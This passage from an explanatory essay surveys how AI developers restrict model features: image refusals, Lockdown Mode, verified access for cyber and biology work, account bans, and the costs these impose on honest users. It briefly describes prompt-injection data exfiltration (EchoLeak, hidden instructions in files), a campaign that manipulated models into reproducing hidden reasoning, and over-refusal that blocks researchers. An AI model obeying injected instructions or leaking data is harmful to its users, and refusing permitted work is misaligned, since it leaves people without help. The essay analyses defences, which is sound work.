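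In September, OpenAI opened image input to the public but restricted what people could do with it. It trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to name a person in a photo, say whether two photos showed the same person, or judge someone's age or race. The model also refused to guess what a picture can't show, such as someone's personality. OpenAI called this rule conservative and hoped to relax it for low-risk questions. Expert testers had received inconsistent readings of medical images, so OpenAI considered the model unfit for any medical function, but it did not include medical questions in its list of trained refusals.

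The early users were a good sample for finding errors but a poor one for finding misuse. At 25,000 descriptions a day, an error that affects one description in 100,000 will appear about every four days. But if one person in 100,000 would try a particular kind of abuse, a random group of 16,000 has only about a 15 percent chance of including at least one of them. Blind volunteers who want help with tasks like reading menus are probably less likely than average to try it. OpenAI partly made up for this by having outside experts attack the model.

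### Kinds of access limit

A developer can keep a channel closed until a user asks for it. Programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, have to grant it network access before it can look things up on the web, and they can restrict it to a list of approved sites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the settings page labels this access "Elevated Risk". OpenAI plans to remove such labels once its safeguards have improved enough.

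A developer can also open access in stages. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a biology model for approved business customers in the United States. In September, OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide.

Developers also often limit a stage of release to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model would go first to selected organisations, and within days to customers on several paid ChatGPT plans and to developers. As the Grok paywall showed, charging for a feature limits who can use it but not what they do with it.

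Age limits work only if the company enforces them reliably, which X did not always do with pornography. An age limit on photo editing might stop some pupils from making fake nudes of classmates, but it would not stop adults from misusing the feature.

Usage caps limit how much one person can do. In November 2026, OpenAI began restricting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without such a rule, anyone who reaches a cap on one account can open another.

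Developers can combine any of these limits with bans on particular uses. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, for example, relaxes many refusals but still blocks password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that OpenAI designed for likely targets of prompt injection, such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

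Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the ways information can leave ChatGPT. In this mode, ChatGPT can open only saved copies of web pages, so it can't send stolen data to a site's owner in a web address. The mode also limits images in answers, which the EchoLeak attack used to send data out. It turns off agent mode and the research tool, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files.

Users can still upload files and images. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still lead to a wrong answer, so the school secretary in the earlier example could still choose the wrong caterer. But the quiz answers in the teacher's folder would be much harder to steal, unless the teacher had connected an app that could send them out.

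The protection also does not affect Codex's network access, and a user can turn it off for a single chat. In large organisations, administrators choose which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app post or change anything unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result. The setting's benefit is clear in principle but unmeasured, since neither of OpenAI's two pages on it gives attack success rates with it on and off.

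### Verified access for security and biology

OpenAI began checking who its users are because a security engineer and a criminal may type the same request. It started a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). By May, the programme had three levels (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

| Level | Who it is for | Work it permits |
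|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | Everyone | General work, with the usual safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and testing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders who pass stronger checks | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to build a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. The standard version declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable software. For users with trusted access, the model built the demonstration but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and tested it on a vulnerable practice system. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less often, so by design it was no more capable than GPT-5.5.

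The checks can greatly affect what a user gets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests in an internal OpenAI test, compared with 1.5 percent for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

Individuals who want trusted access must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a digital credential stored on a physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Members who don't comply return to standard access.

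For biology, OpenAI approves organisations instead of individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover controls against misuse by insiders, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

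These programmes restrict access by person and subject, not by type of input. The terms for biology list approved kinds of research, such as vaccine development, but do not distinguish between a typed question and an uploaded photo.

OpenAI also treats its apps differently from its programming interface, which developers use to build their own products. The research firm Forrester reports in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that organisations must verify their identity before using the newest models. Forrester expected this to involve a government photo ID from a permitted country.

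A second difference is what happens when a monitor suspects GPT-6 Astra of doing something unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops. One likely reason is that there may be nobody watching to approve the action.

### What triggers new safety tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds for severe risks on what a model can do. A model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen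 its safeguards, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI explains the threshold as what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so it doesn't depend on how material reaches the model. Testers should therefore already have connected the tools an attacker would use. Giving customers one of those tools later would not change whether the model meets the threshold, though it could change how many people can misuse the ability.

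Images are less straightforward because a developer that adds them to a model it has already tested as text-only has to judge whether the old results still apply, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

Thresholds for severe harm also fail to catch misuse that requires little capability. Grok could edit a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini without coming near the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. To catch such misuse, a developer could repeat its ordinary refusal tests in every new channel, including tests that combine harmless text with a harmless picture. These tests are cheap compared with a laboratory trial, and they would have to cover edited pictures as well as written answers.

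### Warnings, bans and appeals

A company may first respond to a suspicious request with a warning. In OpenAI's example of the software attack, ChatGPT could display a notice that the chat had been flagged for a possible security risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request and a link to the trusted access programme. This causes honest users little inconvenience and gives professionals a way to continue.

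OpenAI can also restrict an account without closing it. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of security requests, and the monitoring systems use more context. This helps when each request looks harmless alone, but a user may not know why the model has become less helpful.

OpenAI often bans whole networks of accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), another Chinese news report, says the company bans thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week for suspected distillation (training one model on another's answers). If OpenAI banned only one account, the operator could continue with the others. But network bans can also block innocent people if the signals that link accounts are unreliable.

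In early November, many users complained on social media that OpenAI had banned them. According to 机器之心, the complaints came mostly from people who had shared accounts, resold access or bought subscriptions through cheaper countries, but some said they had done nothing wrong. OpenAI had not commented, so 机器之心 could not establish how many users had been banned or why.

Users normally appeal through a link in the email announcing the ban, but some of these users said they never received one. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). It apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

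Anthropic reversed bans in about one in ten appeals in the first half of 2026, according to its published figures. This rate doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, partly because a company can reject an honest user's appeal or accept a dishonest one. To estimate that share, a company would have to review a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed.

### Where limits leak

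The simplest way around a per-account limit is to open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite Anthropic's regional restrictions on access. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had been capped at 100, the companies would have needed about 136,000 more accounts to generate the same traffic.

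People also resell access. Some of the November complaints came from users of software that turns a Codex subscription into a programming interface that other people can use. An identity check then verifies the subscriber but not the person typing. A hardware passkey makes it harder to sell a login, but it can't stop an approved user from passing on somebody else's requests. OpenAI's new usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, require intermediaries who provide access to its models to get approval.

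A function blocked in one product may be available in another from the same company. After X restricted the Grok account, users could still edit photos in the Grok app. Similarly, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does not protect a user who opens Codex.

Information that a company withholds from everyone can still leak through ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, but its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how operators manipulated the models into reproducing it without breaking into a database or cracking any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that it did not offer hard evidence.

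Withholding a model's full reasoning still seems to make copies trained on its public output somewhat weaker. 新智元 reports that in an OpenAI experiment, models trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained only on the summaries and answers that users can see.

Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. People can also avoid access limits altogether by using open-weight models that accept images, so a limit on a commercial model prevents the most harm when that model can do something the open-weight ones can't.

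### Costs to honest users

Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users in 2023. If OpenAI had withheld image input to prevent misuse, it would have denied them help reading menus, labels and letters, as well as descriptions of people. Someone who can't see what a picture shows can't type a description of it instead. Removing speech input would be a minor nuisance to most people but a serious loss to someone who can't use a keyboard.

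OpenAI asked in 2023 whether people with impaired vision should receive special consideration under its rules on images of people. An exemption could give them some of the information the rules withhold, but the company would need a way to tell who qualifies. Asking for medical proof would intrude on users' privacy and exclude people without a formal diagnosis, while accepting anyone's word would let stalkers use the exemption.

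Researchers lose time, and sometimes whole projects, when safeguards block their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so it excludes self-employed biologists and students whose universities have not applied. Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

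Under staged release, organisations outside the United States had to wait almost five months longer for GPT-Rosalind than the first American customers. The delay gave OpenAI time to learn from a small group, but it also denied early access to researchers in countries such as Kenya and Brazil who had done nothing to raise the risk.

Identity checks exclude people who have no government photo ID, or whose ID comes from a country the company does not accept. Refugees may have lost their documents, and political dissidents may have good reason not to give theirs to a company. Stronger account security can also lock users out. People who use OpenAI's Advanced Account Security can no longer recover access by email or text message, and OpenAI warns that they may lose their accounts if they lose every passkey, security key and recovery key.

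### Should developers limit channels or uses?

The best argument for limiting which inputs a service accepts is that the model doesn't have to judge anyone's purpose. If a service doesn't accept photos, a stalker can't use it to find out where one was taken, however innocent the question sounds. The company also doesn't have to inspect private files or collect identity documents. And because ordinary software enforces the limit, users can't get around it with a cleverly worded request.

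The main objection to closing a channel is that nearly everyone who loses it is harmless. The table uses the earlier screening example, in which 100 of a million uploads are harmful, and compares that example's classifier with closing the channel in two cases. In the first, nobody could do the same harm another way. In the second, 80 of the 100 harmful users could type their request instead. All the figures are invented.

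| Policy | Harmful attempts stopped | Harmless uploads lost | Harmless uploads lost per harmful attempt stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block uploads the classifier flags | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Close the channel, no substitute | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Close the channel, 80 users type instead | 20 | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Compared with the classifier, closing the channel with no substitute would stop five more harmful attempts but block about 990,000 more harmless uploads, or 198,000 for each additional attempt stopped. That might be worthwhile if each attempt could cause a disaster, but not if it would produce a fraudulent invoice. If most harmful users could type their requests instead, closing the channel would stop fewer attempts than the classifier. For a fair comparison, the first row would also have to include blocked users who then succeed by typing, though a rule against the use itself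 can cover typed requests too.

A major advantage of limiting uses is that one rule can cover many kinds of input. A ban on sexualised edits of real people can apply to an uploaded photo, a written description and every app the company runs. But someone has to recognise the forbidden use, and many requests are equally useful to attackers and defenders. OpenAI therefore also considers who the user is. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This helps professionals who can prove who they are but disadvantages those who can't.

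Limits on uses are much weaker against prompt injection, because the user's own request is innocent. Restricting connections works better here, as in the example of the teacher's quiz answers.

The restrictions also differ in whether the people who lose a feature are the ones protected. A ban on photo uploads takes the feature away from millions of users to protect strangers. Someone who turns on Lockdown Mode gives up live browsing to protect their own data, and can turn the setting off if they want browsing back.
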